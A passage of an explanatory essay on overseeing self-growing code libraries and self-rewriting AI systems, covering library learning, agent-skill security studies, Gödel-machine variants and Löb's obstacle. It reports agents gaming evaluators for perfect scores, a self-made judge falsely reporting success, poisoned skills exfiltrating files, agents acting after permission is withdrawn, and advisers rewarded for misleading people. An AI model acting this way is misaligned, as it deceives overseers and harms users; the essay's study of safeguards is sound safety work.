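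Finally, the system can keep a record of what the guide proposed, including the programs that the search rejected or discarded as duplicates. A million programs of 100 characters each take up only about 100 megabytes, but if a single task produced that many, reading them at one second each would take about 35 eight-hour days. Auditors would have to rely on software to find patterns, such as a guide that repeatedly ranks one kind of solution too low for the search to reach. For systems like Narcissus, they could start with the language model's original attempts. Hinnerichs and colleagues had only 5 to 25 of these per task when they used DeepSeek's models for text editing and a set of ARC puzzles. Auditors could also rerun the search with a different guide and see whether the resulting program changes.

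## Overseeing a library that keeps growing and changing

An audit of a guide and its programs starts to go out of date when the system adds a routine to its library. An overseer therefore needs to know how the system chooses new routines, what else changes when a routine changes, and which checks to repeat.

### How compression chooses routines

In its compressing phase, DreamCoder looks for the library *L* that minimises

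size(*L*) + Σ<sub>*x*</sub> size(*ρ*<sub>*x*</sub>),

where *ρ*<sub>*x*</sub> is the shortest version it can find of its solution to task *x*, written with the routines in *L*. Ellis and colleagues measure size in bits, but counting symbols gives the same idea.

Suppose a fragment of 10 symbols appears in 20 programs, where it takes up 200 symbols. If the system stores the fragment once and each program calls it by a one-symbol name, the total falls to 10 + 20 = 30. In general, storing a fragment of *s* symbols that appears *n* times saves

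*sn* − (*s* + *n*)

symbols, which is 170 here. A fragment that appears once is never worth storing, but a 10-symbol fragment that appears only twice already saves 8 symbols.

Shared fragments can be hard to see. One DreamCoder program doubles every item in a list and another subtracts one from every item. Both contain the general routine `map`, which applies an operation to each item, but the routine becomes visible only after DreamCoder rewrites the programs. There are about 10<sup>14</sup> ways to rewrite them within the limits that Ellis and colleagues set, so DreamCoder needs a special data structure to search them.

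A faster successor called Stitch skips the rewriting and looks for patterns in the code as it stands. Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2022), in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, illustrate it with three programs that contain these expressions:

```
3 + (2 + 4) * 2
3 + 4 * (3 + x)
2 * (3 + x * (2 + 1))
```

Stitch starts with an empty template and fills it in piece by piece, for example `3 + ?` and then `3 + ? * ?`. Filling in a blank can never make a template fit in more places, so Stitch can calculate the most that any completed version could shorten the programs. It discards the template if it has already found a better one. Stitch was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's method, used about a hundredth of the memory, and could compress a few hundred programs in seconds or minutes.

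The routine that saves the most symbols across these three programs is `fn0(a, b) = 3 + a * b`, but "three more than a product" isn't a concept people use, and a reader might waste time wondering why the number is 3. On a set of technical drawings, Stitch found a much more natural routine, which draws a regular polygon of a given size and number of sides. Compression often finds human concepts because people also name the things they use repeatedly, but the objective measures only how many symbols a routine saves.

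### Short programs on top of deep libraries

DreamCoder's sorting program is far easier to read as five library calls than as 32 calls to the starting operations. But its main component, which finds the *n*th largest item, sits four layers deep in a library of about 20 routines. Anyone checking the five calls also has to check that component, the routine it uses to find the largest item, and the `filter` routine which that one uses.

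Sharing routines is still worthwhile for a reader, who has to learn each one only once. It also concentrates risk, because a fault in a routine affects every program that uses it. Developers can't easily avoid this risk by keeping libraries shallow, because deeper libraries were strongly associated with solving more tasks across DreamCoder's domains, with a correlation of 0.79.

### What one changed routine affects

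Here is a small invented library based on the sorting example. `first_big` returns the first number above 10 in a list.

| Routine | Calls directly | Routines that depend on it, directly or indirectly |
|---|---|---|
| `filter` | none | 6 |
| `first_big` | `filter` | 0 |
| `largest` | `filter` | 4 |
| `nth_largest` | `largest`, `filter` | 3 |
| `sort` | `nth_largest` | 1 |
| `median` | `sort` | 0 |
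| `top_three` | `nth_largest` | 0 |

All six other routines depend on `filter`, three by calling it directly and three through the routines they call. Software can count these dependencies automatically if each routine declares what it calls. In *EvoSkill3D* (2026), for example, a controller checks that every declared dependency exists and that no chain of dependencies leads back to its start.

Now suppose the system finds a faster `filter` that keeps the right items but returns them in a different order. `largest` still works, and so does everything built on it, because the largest number in a list doesn't depend on the order. But `first_big` may now return 30 for the list [4, 12, 30], when the right answer is 12. An auditor who approved `first_big` last week would find its code unchanged.

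If the proofs about the other routines rely on the details of `filter`'s code, the system has to redo all seven proofs after the change. It can avoid most of this work by giving each routine a specification and letting proofs about its callers use only that specification, as Dafny does for calls between methods. The new `filter` then needs one proof, that it meets the old specification, and the other six proofs remain valid.

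These specifications would also have caught the fault. `first_big` can be proved correct only if the specification of `filter` requires it to preserve order, and the faster version violates that requirement. If the developers had relied on tests, they might never have written the requirement down. When a specification itself has to change, the system must recheck the direct callers, but it has to recheck their callers only if the direct callers' specifications change as well.

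Some designers of language-model agents have adopted a similar structure. In *GraSP* (2026), each skill carries a precondition, a postcondition and a verifier.

Skills that work separately can still fail together. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tested skills trained into small language models. Tested alone, 70 of 72 skills would have passed, yet every ordered pair interfered when the model had to use both in one call. Repairing a skill to work in combination largely erased the original skill. These skills were stored in weights, where interference happens easily, so the result warns of a possible problem in code but doesn't show that it occurs there. Testing every ordered pair in a library of 1,000 routines would take 999,000 tests, whereas a list of dependencies shows which combinations are in use.

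### Whether systems reuse what they learn

Checking a routine is worth the effort only if later programs call it. DreamCoder's later programs did reuse its routines, but the evidence of reuse in systems based on language models was poor at first.

Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, examined two systems for mathematics. LEGO-Prover had stored over 20,000 lemmas to help it write formal proofs. Only 1,233 of them were included in the prompts for its final, successful attempts, and just one appeared word for word in more than one solution. TroVE, which stores Python functions, ended up with 15 and reused them in three of its correct answers across 3,201 questions. It was more accurate in three of the four subjects tested when it couldn't use its library.

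The same researchers found in *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025) that each LEGO-Prover attempt cost about six times as much as an attempt by a simpler method with no library, and that LEGO-Prover's advantage disappeared at equal cost. *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (2025) also suggests that TroVE's gains came largely from making more attempts. The tasks may partly explain these results, since the mathematics questions were varied and Python's standard libraries already covered much of what they had in common.

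Newer agents do reuse code. In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs to control robots and save useful routines for later tasks. On the first half of the hardest set of tasks, programs by Claude Opus 5 imported 202 different routines a total of 660 times. One routine, for gripping a bowl by its rim, was used in 66 later programs. The library raised success rates by an average of 12 points where a model had succeeded 30–80% of the time without it, but by only 3 points below that range and 0.9 above it.

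Performance depended heavily on what the library contained. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded on 46.9% of the hardest tasks with no library, 42.4% with one it wrote itself, and 60.6% with one that Opus wrote. In another benchmark, described in *SoK* (2026), models scored 1.3 points lower on average with skills they had written for themselves.

An overseer should therefore measure reuse instead of assuming it. A high retrieval rate doesn't show that the retrieved procedures helped, as *LAGO* (2026) points out about its own agents, which took 78.8–86.4% of their working procedures from the library. If nothing calls a routine, deleting it is the simplest way to make it safe.

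### Safety of libraries that agents write

Agent skills are the closest thing in wide use to a library that an AI grows for itself. A skill is a folder of instructions for a particular kind of task, sometimes with code. In *How Agent Skills Evolve*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied 84,200 skills on GitHub. Only 14.6% contained scripts, so evidence about skills applies imperfectly to a library made of programs. Only 35.2% included steps for checking the result.

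Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested agents that reuse their own tools. In one case, an agent wrote a tool to unpack an archive into a folder. It then had to unpack a second archive, which might contain a file path designed to overwrite a system file. Across 25 such cases and eight models, the agents behaved unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. The tool was faulty in slightly more than half of these failures. In the rest, the tool was sound but the agent used it without the necessary checks, so reviewing the tool alone would not have revealed the problem.

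Stored experience can also make an agent less likely to refuse harmful requests. A coding agent refused 99.4% of them at first, but only 54.4% after it had summarised lessons from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks, even though its weights hadn't changed. Telling it to treat the lessons as references and decide independently raised the figure to 66.9%. The models tested are now old, but their successors have similar problems.

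In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to write a Git hook, a script that runs automatically when a programmer uses the version-control tool Git. The hook sends private configuration files to an outside address, and the user asks the agent to save it as the standard convention. Much later, a request for "the standard Git hooks" leads the agent to do the same thing again. Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods, clearing everything except the library before the final tasks. All 21 saved unsafe skills, and 15 later caused harm during harmless tasks. When the researchers replaced the earlier malicious requests with harmless ones, the average rate of harm fell from 13.1% to 1.5%.

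A library can also go wrong without an attacker. One of the robot agents in *SEAR* wrote a routine to judge whether it had placed an object correctly. It calibrated the routine on 16 attempts, three of which were failures, and in all three the object happened not to have moved. The routine later reported success 699 times, and 91% of those reports were wrong. The agent used these reports to decide when to stop trying. It also recorded as fact that the routine was reliable, and later sessions inherited that record. The agent succeeded on 4.6% of tasks, while two otherwise identical runs succeeded on 15.5% and 23.6%.

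Systems that import routines from strangers also risk importing vulnerable or malicious ones. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scanned 31,132 shared skills and found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% and severe patterns in 5.2%. Confirmed malicious skills are much rarer. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 among 98,380 skills, and *MalSkills* (2026) confirmed 400 among about 150,000. But 262 of those 400 were in marketplaces that already had security checks.

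Automatic scanners also raise many false alarms. One marketplace flagged 46.8% of its skills. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,887 flagged cases with the software projects they belonged to, and only 15 still looked suspicious. An inspector would have had to read about 190 alarms for each one worth pursuing. The study also found that an attacker could take over seven abandoned projects, and with them 121 skills that people had already chosen to trust.

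Edits meant to make a skill safer don't always do so. Huang and colleagues examined 876 edits that developers made to improve security. One scanner found fewer serious risks after 15.2% of the edits and more after 12.5%. Scanners are unreliable, so many of the other edits may have helped in ways this one couldn't detect, but nobody had a test that would show it.

### A routine for the overseer

The faster `filter` shows how an overseer could handle a change, assuming the system can't alter the code that performs the checks.

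1. Save the new version next to the old one, with a record of where it came from and which checks it passed. The system in *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (2026) keeps old versions for auditors but runs only the latest, and it logs every decision to accept or reject a skill. For an imported routine, the record should identify the exact code, so that a new owner can't replace it unnoticed.
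2. Review the routine before admitting it. If its specification and permissions are unchanged, a proof checker can do most of the work. Otherwise, a person should read the change. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) recommends that each package list its dependencies, its permissions and any network addresses it uses. According to *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), users can't inspect most of a shared skill's authority in this way before they install it.
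3. Run regression tests, which check that things that used to work still do. Here they should cover all six dependent routines and a sample of past tasks. One of these tests would probably catch the fault in `first_big`. The system can then use the new version for a small share of its work before adopting it everywhere, as *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (2026) proposes.
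4. Limit what the routine may call. `filter` has no reason to open a file or use the network, so the system should block both, including through other routines. Permissions also need checking for each complete program. A routine that reads files and a routine that sends messages may both be acceptable, but a program that calls one after the other can leak a file.
5. Remove routines that prove unsafe or that nothing uses. Programs that still call a routine need a replacement or their own copy of its code. In the compression example, giving all 20 programs their own copy would turn 30 symbols back into 200. The overseer also has to find what the routine left behind. Deleting the robot's faulty judge would not delete the agent's note that it was reliable.

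Skills need to be checked even after they join the library. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) notes that a flawed skill otherwise stays until something prompts a revision. Mao and colleagues tested a method that checks skills both when an agent writes them and when it reuses them. The method removes or narrows unsafe instructions and retires skills that lead to harm. Harm in the final tasks fell from 21.3% to 4.0%. Without retirement, the agent retrieved unsafe skills twice as often.

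The method also reduced the share of harmless final tasks that the agent completed, from 53.3% to 40.7%. A second version accepted a repair only if the skill still worked on a set of harmless tasks. With that version, the harm rate was 5.3% and the agent completed 52.0% of the harmless final tasks. The result is encouraging, but every agent in the study used the same language model, and a stronger one might write unsafe skills that are harder to recognise.

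People would have to leave most of the checking to software. If a library changes 20 routines a day and each has 30 dependents, 600 routines need retesting. A computer could do this easily, but a person who spent five minutes on each would need 50 hours. Human reviewers would do better to read changes to specifications and permissions, which should be much rarer. Removing duplicates also helps. One of the libraries in *LAGO* began with 123 procedures, shrank to about 80 when the system merged similar ones, and had only 86 after 150 more tasks.

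## Bounding a system that rewrites its own code

The checks on a growing library work only if the system can't alter the code that performs them. But some researchers want systems that can rewrite all of their own code, because a system that improves its own search could get better at everything else.

### Why changes to the machinery undo earlier assurances

Adding a routine gives the search one more piece to build with, but changing the search, the learning procedure or the evaluator affects how the system chooses every later program. Suppose the toy search from the first section tries programs of at most two steps and has the example [4, 9, 2] → 9. Only `tail` followed by `first` passes. The system then edits its search to allow up to three steps, and three programs pass. One returns the second item, one the largest and one the second-to-last. The same example no longer determines what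 the chosen program will do with other lists.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) makes a similar point about learning in general. A limited number of corrections can reliably teach a system only while the range of models it can reach stays bounded. If the system widens that range, its earlier safety training may stop working in new situations.

Changes to the evaluator are more dangerous. If the system speeds up its tests by running only the first example, later routines enter the library after a weaker check, but the records still show a pass. An engineer might also prove that the search can produce only programs that never change a file, but that proof may no longer hold once the system rewrites the search code. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) therefore calls for standards that people can test independently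 of the rule being revised.

### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed letting a system change anything, provided it first proves that the change is worthwhile. As Schmidhuber (2003) explains in *Gödel Machines*, it would work like this:

1. The machine starts with a program that has two parts. One part acts in the world, and the other searches for proofs. The machine also has axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, the costs of its actions and what people know about its environment. A utility function defines how much success it can expect over the rest of its life.
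2. The proof searcher generates possible rewrites and tries to prove that each one is useful.
3. A rewrite qualifies if the machine proves that

   *u*(make this rewrite now) > *u*(keep the current program and go on searching),

   where *u* is the expected utility.
4. The machine then makes the rewrite, which can replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side accounts for any better rewrite the machine might find later. The machine therefore won't accept a small improvement now if the expected result of waiting is better. For this reason, Schmidhuber calls each accepted rewrite globally optimal, assuming the axioms are consistent.

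The proof covers only expected utility as defined by the current utility function. If that function ignores harm to bystanders, the machine could correctly prove that a harmful rewrite is worthwhile. If the axioms about the environment are wrong, the proof may not hold in the real world. The Gödel machine therefore needs a good specification and an accurate world model, as Guaranteed Safe AI does.

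The design has stayed theoretical partly because finding the proofs would take too long. The initial searcher divides its time among short programs that write proofs, and a program's share shrinks exponentially with its length. If there are 50 possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets about one step in every 10<sup>34</sup>. A computer running 10<sup>18</sup> steps per second would take about 300 million years to give it a single step. The search is optimal in a technical sense, because this delay factor doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem. The machine could replace its searcher with a faster one, but only after the initial searcher had found the first proof.

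Many useful changes also can't practically be proven useful. One of Schmidhuber's examples is doubling the speed of a subroutine, where the benefit is obvious. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of adding a new testing tool to a coding agent. Whether the tool helps depends on how the agent's underlying language model was trained, and it might even confuse the model. Schmidhuber argues that if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, humans can't do much either. But engineers often adopt changes that worked in tests without proving that they are useful.

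### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove from a set of axioms, *T*, that the action is safe. It wants to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. It can't check all of the successor's actions in advance, so it needs a general argument:

1. The successor takes an action only if *T* proves that the action is safe.
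2. If *T* proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe.
3. Therefore, everything the successor does is safe.

The agent can confirm the first step by examining the successor's code. It has to prove the second step, however obvious it looks, using only *T*, and Löb's theorem limits when it can. For any statement *S*, the theorem shows that if *T* proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *S* is true", then *T* also proves *S*. An agent that could prove the second step for every action could therefore prove that every action is safe, including disastrous ones. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains, a proof system can prove that its own proof of a statement would be correct only if it can already prove the statement.

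The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let *S* be "pressing this button is safe", and let *L* be the sentence "if *T* proves *L*, then *S*".

1. Suppose *T* proves *L*. Anyone can check that proof mechanically, so *T* also proves that *T* proves *L*. Together with *L*, this gives a proof of *S*. So if *T* proves *L*, then *T* proves *S*.
2. This argument can be carried out within *T*. If *T* also proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *S*", the two combine to give "if *T* proves *L*, then *S*".
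3. But that sentence is *L*, so *T* has now proved *L*.
4. By the first step, *T* proves *S*.

The argument never uses any facts about the button.

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. An agent "tiles" if it approves successors that are much like itself and have similar goals, and those successors then do the same. The difficulty of proving that such a successor is trustworthy is called the Löbian obstacle. It would presumably also restrict a Gödel machine whenever the value of a rewrite depends on trusting proofs that the new version will find later.

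### Ways round the obstacle and their costs

An agent can prove that its successor's reasoning is sound if the successor uses weaker axioms. But that successor needs an even weaker successor. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes the resulting sequence of agents with weaker and weaker theories. If the first agent starts with 100 levels of axioms and each rewrite uses up one, the sequence ends after 100 rewrites.

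*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) argues that the paradoxes remain even if the rule for action is relaxed so that an agent can act once it proves that a proof of safety exists, without finding the proof itself. Too much trust in successors causes a different failure. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* describes how incorrect reasoning can let an agent put off an important task forever. For example, an agent that has to press a button could conclude every day that tomorrow's version will press it, so no version ever does.

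A weaker logic is another option. Löb's theorem relies on standard principles of reasoning, such as the principle that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes two logics that avoid the theorem and argues that they still describe human-like knowledge well. However, an agent limited to either logic cannot use some of the reasoning that standard models of knowledge allow.

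The obstacle also doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch conditions under which agents that maximize expected utility keep their properties over time. But even small risks add up over a long series of rewrites, just as they do over many steps in Guaranteed Safe AI. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) studies when a system can accept an unlimited number of improvements while the risks shrink quickly enough to keep their total finite. Doing both is possible in some settings but provably impossible in others.

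For a program-built AI, the most practical solution is to keep the axioms and the proof checker outside the part that can change. Each rewrite then needs a proof of a specific property, such as that the new search code never writes to the disk. The system doesn't have to prove that its own reasoning is sound, because people have already decided to trust the checker. The SafeJIT proof doesn't rely on the compiler's judgment either. However, the system can't adopt a better standard of proof by itself, and it can prove only the properties that people know how to specify.

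*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no checker that always finishes, even a fixed one, can accept every improvement and reject everything else. The proof uses a candidate whose behaviour depends on the checker's decision, such as one that runs the checker on itself, then performs badly if accepted and well if rejected. Developers can avoid this problem by choosing from a finite list of candidates and testing each for a limited time. This guarantees that they find the candidate with the best test score, but not that it will do well outside the tests.

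### Systems that test instead of proving

The Darwin Gödel Machine accepts this limitation and replaces proofs with tests. It starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a program with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. It then repeats a cycle:

1. It selects an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. A fixed procedure examines the agent's test results and suggests an improvement.
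3. The agent edits its own code to make the improvement, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of coding tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

After 80 cycles, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software issues. A separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The language models were old, and current ones score much higher without this help, but the improvement came entirely from the code around the model. For example, the system changed its code to replace specific pieces of text instead of rewriting whole files, and to make several attempts and choose the best. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues switched to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, the evolved code scored 59.5% and the original code 19.0%.

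Keeping weaker agents helped, because the best agent's ancestors included two that scored lower than their parents. But a high score doesn't necessarily mean that an agent will have good descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found only a weak correlation of 0.285 between the scores that guided the Darwin Gödel Machine and the success of an agent's descendants. Their system instead judges each agent by

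successes / (successes + failures),

counted over the agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tests and its descendants pass 4 of 20, while agent B passes 4 of 10 and its descendants pass 14 of 20. Agent A has the better score of its own, but its family passes 33% of tests and agent B's passes 60%, so the system would usually develop B.

This measure had a correlation of 0.778 with later success. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7%, only two tasks more than the Darwin Gödel Machine, which reached 53.3% with more than twice as much processor time. Wang and colleagues also prove that perfect knowledge of an agent's future descendants would be enough to imitate a Gödel machine, but the theorem assumes that proofs take no resources, that tests can be repeated under the same conditions and that only the final agent's score matters. The last two assumptions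 make sense for coding benchmarks, but not for a system that can do lasting harm while it improves.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also let the system rewrite the procedure that proposes improvements. The system added a way to track its performance and a memory of what had worked. It first improved itself on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, then moved to the new task of grading mathematics. Within 50 cycles, its improved procedure had produced a grader that scored 0.630, while the original procedure typically produced none that scored above 0. Part of the early gain came from learning to put answers in the right format. Still, the result suggests that a change to the improvement procedure can affect work in fields where nobody tested it.

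*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the evaluator itself can change. For coding, an AI reviewer grades the code that an AI coder writes, and both improve over time. The reviewer stays fixed for a set period, and a new one can replace it only by scoring higher on examples with known answers. The system then deletes all scores that depended on the old reviewer. If the estimates of the reviewers' accuracy on those examples are off by at most one percentage point, the new reviewer can be at most two points less accurate on them than the old one. The best coder passed 82.1% of unseen tasks, compared with 75.0% for a system with a fixed evaluator.

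| System | What it can rewrite | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | All of its software | Its hardware |
| Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines | Tools, prompts and workflow | The selection of agents, the tests and the model's weights |
| Hyperagents | These and the procedure that proposes changes | The selection of agents, the tests and the model's weights |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | These and the AI evaluators, at set times | The examples with known answers, the scoring code and the model's weights |

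### What each safeguard guarantees

| Safeguard | What it guarantees if it works | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed evaluator and proof checker | Every accepted version passed the same checks | The checks omit something or go out of date |
| Frozen core | The most important code stays as people audited it | The rest of the system behaves badly in ways the core doesn't detect |
| Human approval | No change takes effect until a person accepts it | The person misunderstands the change |
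| Sandboxing | The program can't directly affect anything outside | People act on its harmful output |
| Reversible changes | People can restore an earlier version | The harm has already happened, or the earlier version is no longer safe |

A fixed evaluator prevents the system from making its own tests easier, but the system can still exploit them. In a side experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that one variant of the Darwin Gödel Machine earned a perfect score by defeating the measure instead of solving the problem. They suggest a frozen core that could evaluate the rest of the system and halt it. The system must be unable to edit this core, not just instructed to leave it alone. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) also fixes the safety criteria for each change before the test runs, so nobody can adjust them to suit the results.

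Checks can go out of date even if nobody tampers with them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, describe an agent that asks for permission before every protected action. To save time, it starts storing the answer and asks again only when the version number of its access token changes. The new version passes every test. Later, the service adds a way to withdraw permission without changing the version number. The agent then keeps acting after its permission is withdrawn, whereas the original, slower program would have stopped.

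In the experiments, 22 of 48 runs kept an unsafe program after such a change because the system relied on old test scores. Every affected archive contained a correct program the system could have used. When the system updated its scores with new tests, all 48 runs chose programs that passed, although three of those programs proved unsafe in a separate set of tests.

Rejecting bad changes can still leave an unsafe program running. In 14 cases, the current program and both proposed replacements failed. Keeping the current program left the system unsafe every time, while restoring the original made it safe every time. The original may also become unsafe when conditions change, so the system should test it again before restoring it, and pause if no version passes. These precautions can preserve some of the benefits of self-improvement. With full testing or a tested fallback, the final programs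 in the main study were all correct and still cut running costs by more than 43%, not counting the tests.

Restoring an old program doesn't undo what the new one did. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) notes that a rollback restores only the computer's state, so a robot needs limits on what it can try before anyone accepts a change. It also recommends that no modifiable part of the system should both propose and judge a change.

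The safeguards therefore work best together. People could keep the checker and the permissions in a frozen core, run new versions in a sandbox, and require human approval for changes to the search or the evaluator. The system could still add ordinary routines automatically. Requiring approval would slow down changes to the search and the evaluator, but those are the changes that can invalidate earlier checks.

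### Whether readable edits help when there are thousands

Readable edits are useful when there are few enough for people to read. The SWE-bench run of the Darwin Gödel Machine made 80 new agents in about two weeks, roughly six a day, so a programmer could have read every change. At ten minutes per edit, reading 5,000 edits would take one person more than 100 eight-hour days. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues warn that self-improving systems could eventually change much faster than people can audit them.

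An archive can make this much less work, because someone who wants to use one agent needs to read only the edits that led to it. If every agent has two descendants, an archive of 5,000 agents is about 12 edits deep, and a person could read any agent's history in two hours. But if a system makes 5,000 successive edits to a single program, all of them may matter. The final code could also be hard to follow even if each edit was clear, though it needn't turn into the noise that Wyeth expects.

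Reviewers could focus on edits to the search and the evaluator, but those edits may be hard to separate from the rest. In the coding runs of the Red Queen Gödel Machine, 83–90% of accepted edits changed code that the coder and the reviewer shared. An edit that helps the system write programs may therefore also change how it judges them. Developers could prevent this by giving the evaluator its own copy of the code, but would lose some of the efficiency of improving both at once.

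Reviewers also can't tell from reading an edit how conditions will change later. The edit that made an agent store its permissions was short, sensible and correct when the agent made it, so a careful reviewer would probably have approved it. Recording the assumption that permissions change only when the version number does would have been more useful, because software could then have flagged the edit when the service changed its rules.

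None of these systems retrained its language model, so people could in principle read everything that changed. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that future versions could also rewrite their own training code. A reviewer could read a one-number edit to that code in seconds, but the edit might change billions of weights that nobody knows how to read.

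## Checking whether capability comes without goals

Even a program-built AI that never rewrote its own code could be dangerous if it pursued goals that people hadn't given it. Some researchers think this needn't happen. They regard intelligence as a capacity for solving problems, and think developers would have to add agency, which means choosing goals and pursuing them through action over time.

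### Chollet on intelligence and goals

Chollet makes this claim most clearly in a 2024 interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, published by Preposterous Universe. He describes intelligence as a conversion ratio that measures how well a system turns experience and built-in knowledge into the ability to handle new situations. He calls it "just a pathfinding ability" and says it doesn't imply that the system has goals or values of its own. To build something like Skynet, the AI in the *Terminator* films, someone would have to add autonomous sensing, autonomous action, a value system and the ability to set goals without supervision. Chollet thinks such a machine would become dangerous even before anyone made it intelligent. Without those additions, he expects intelligence to be dangerous only because people can misuse it, as they can other tools. In another interview, according to Metacast's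 *Pattern Recognition vs True Intelligence*, he calls intelligence a tool for turning information into useful models.

Chollet's 2017 essay on the intelligence explosion makes a different argument, that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, and "is not a superpower". These passages are quoted in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) by MIRI, a research institute that studies risks from advanced AI. If Chollet is right, there are limits to how much power a very intelligent system could gain, but it might still seek power. MIRI replies that people have nuclear weapons and octopuses don't, whatever one calls the difference between them.

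In the 2024 interview, Chollet says that a system would have general intelligence if it could use a few examples of each new problem to efficiently write a correct new program for it. But he doesn't argue that program synthesis is less likely to produce goals than other methods, and his claim would apply equally to a neural network with the same ability. The view that AI built from synthesized programs is less likely to have goals therefore needs a further argument.

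### A benchmark that requires finding goals

Chollet's newer work seems somewhat at odds with his distinction. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), he called for tests of how well AI systems explore unfamiliar environments and infer their rules. He discussed such a test, ARC-AGI-3, in Lightcone's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (March 2026). According to Summify, the test puts an AI into small video games without instructions. The AI has to explore, set its own goals, build a model of the game by trial and error and carry out a plan. The AI's score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people, who typically master a game in hundreds to thousands of actions.

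Suppose a game contains a key, a locked door and a pit. The player has to guess that going through the door wins, and choose to fetch the key before trying it. The designer has already decided what counts as winning, so the player is discovering a goal and choosing steps towards it. A system could be excellent at this and do nothing once the game ended, so a high score wouldn't show that it has lasting goals of its own.

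Doing well on ARC-AGI-3 would show that a system can sense, act and set goals without supervision, at least inside a game. Chollet says someone would have to add four things to make a dangerous machine, and these are three of them. If general intelligence includes doing well on ARC-AGI-3, developers will add all three in the ordinary course of their work. Only the fourth, a value system, would still be separate. Summify also reports that Ndea wants to remove people from the process of continuous improvement, which would give its system more autonomy than most tools have.

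### A synthesizer that returns a program and stops

The claim is easier to defend for a particular design than for intelligence in general. A synthesizer could work like this:

```
synthesize(task, limit):
    for each program p, in the order the guide ranks them:
        if the limit has been reached: return "none found"
        if p passes the task's checks: return p
```

The goal is in `task`, where anyone can read or replace it. The synthesizer doesn't run the finished program in the world, and nothing in this code gives it a goal about how people use the result.

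Holden Karnofsky drew a similar distinction between tools and agents, which Gwern quotes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool calculates which action would score best and shows the calculation to a person, while an agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and it has no reason to trick the driver into taking it.

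In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, extends this idea by proposing that many AI services could together do everything people expect of a general AI. According to Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)*, a service delivers bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler's main example is machine translation. A translation system benefits from knowing about history, chemistry and human motives, but however intelligent it becomes, its task is still only to translate the text it is given.

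One of Drexler's designs looks a lot like a program-built AI. An interface turns a person's request into a formal specification. The system then generates candidate designs, simulates and scores them, and stores useful results in a shared library. Drexler expects developers to optimise each part for its own task, which discourages activities outside that task because they waste resources.

Even a system that only gives advice can have an incentive to manipulate people. Suppose a plan is worth 10 if someone carries it out. An honest description persuades 60% of people, and a misleading one persuades 90%. If developers score the adviser by results, the honest description scores an average of 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the misleading one scores 9. Drexler suggests scoring the advice on what would happen if the person accepted it. Both descriptions then score 10, so the adviser gains nothing by misleading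 anyone. But he warns that competition may favour advisers that people find appealing over those that give good advice.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a related design in 2025 called Scientist AI. It would form theories to explain its data and answer questions with probabilities, without trying to make anything happen. It could also estimate the chance that another AI's proposed action would cause harm, so that people could block the action if the chance was too high. If the design worked, it would support the claim that an AI can be intelligent without having goals. But because it relies on neural networks, it would give no reason to prefer synthesized programs.

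Drexler concedes that there is "no bright line" between agents and other systems, and that services working together could develop unintended agent-like behaviour. In its reply to Chollet, MIRI similarly argues that if a hundred systems together pursue a goal coherently, the practical consequences are the same as if one system did.

### Whether people would leave the tool as a tool

It would take very little code to turn the synthesizer into an agent:

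```
repeat:
    task = the task that would best serve the goal
    program = synthesize(task, limit)
    run program
```

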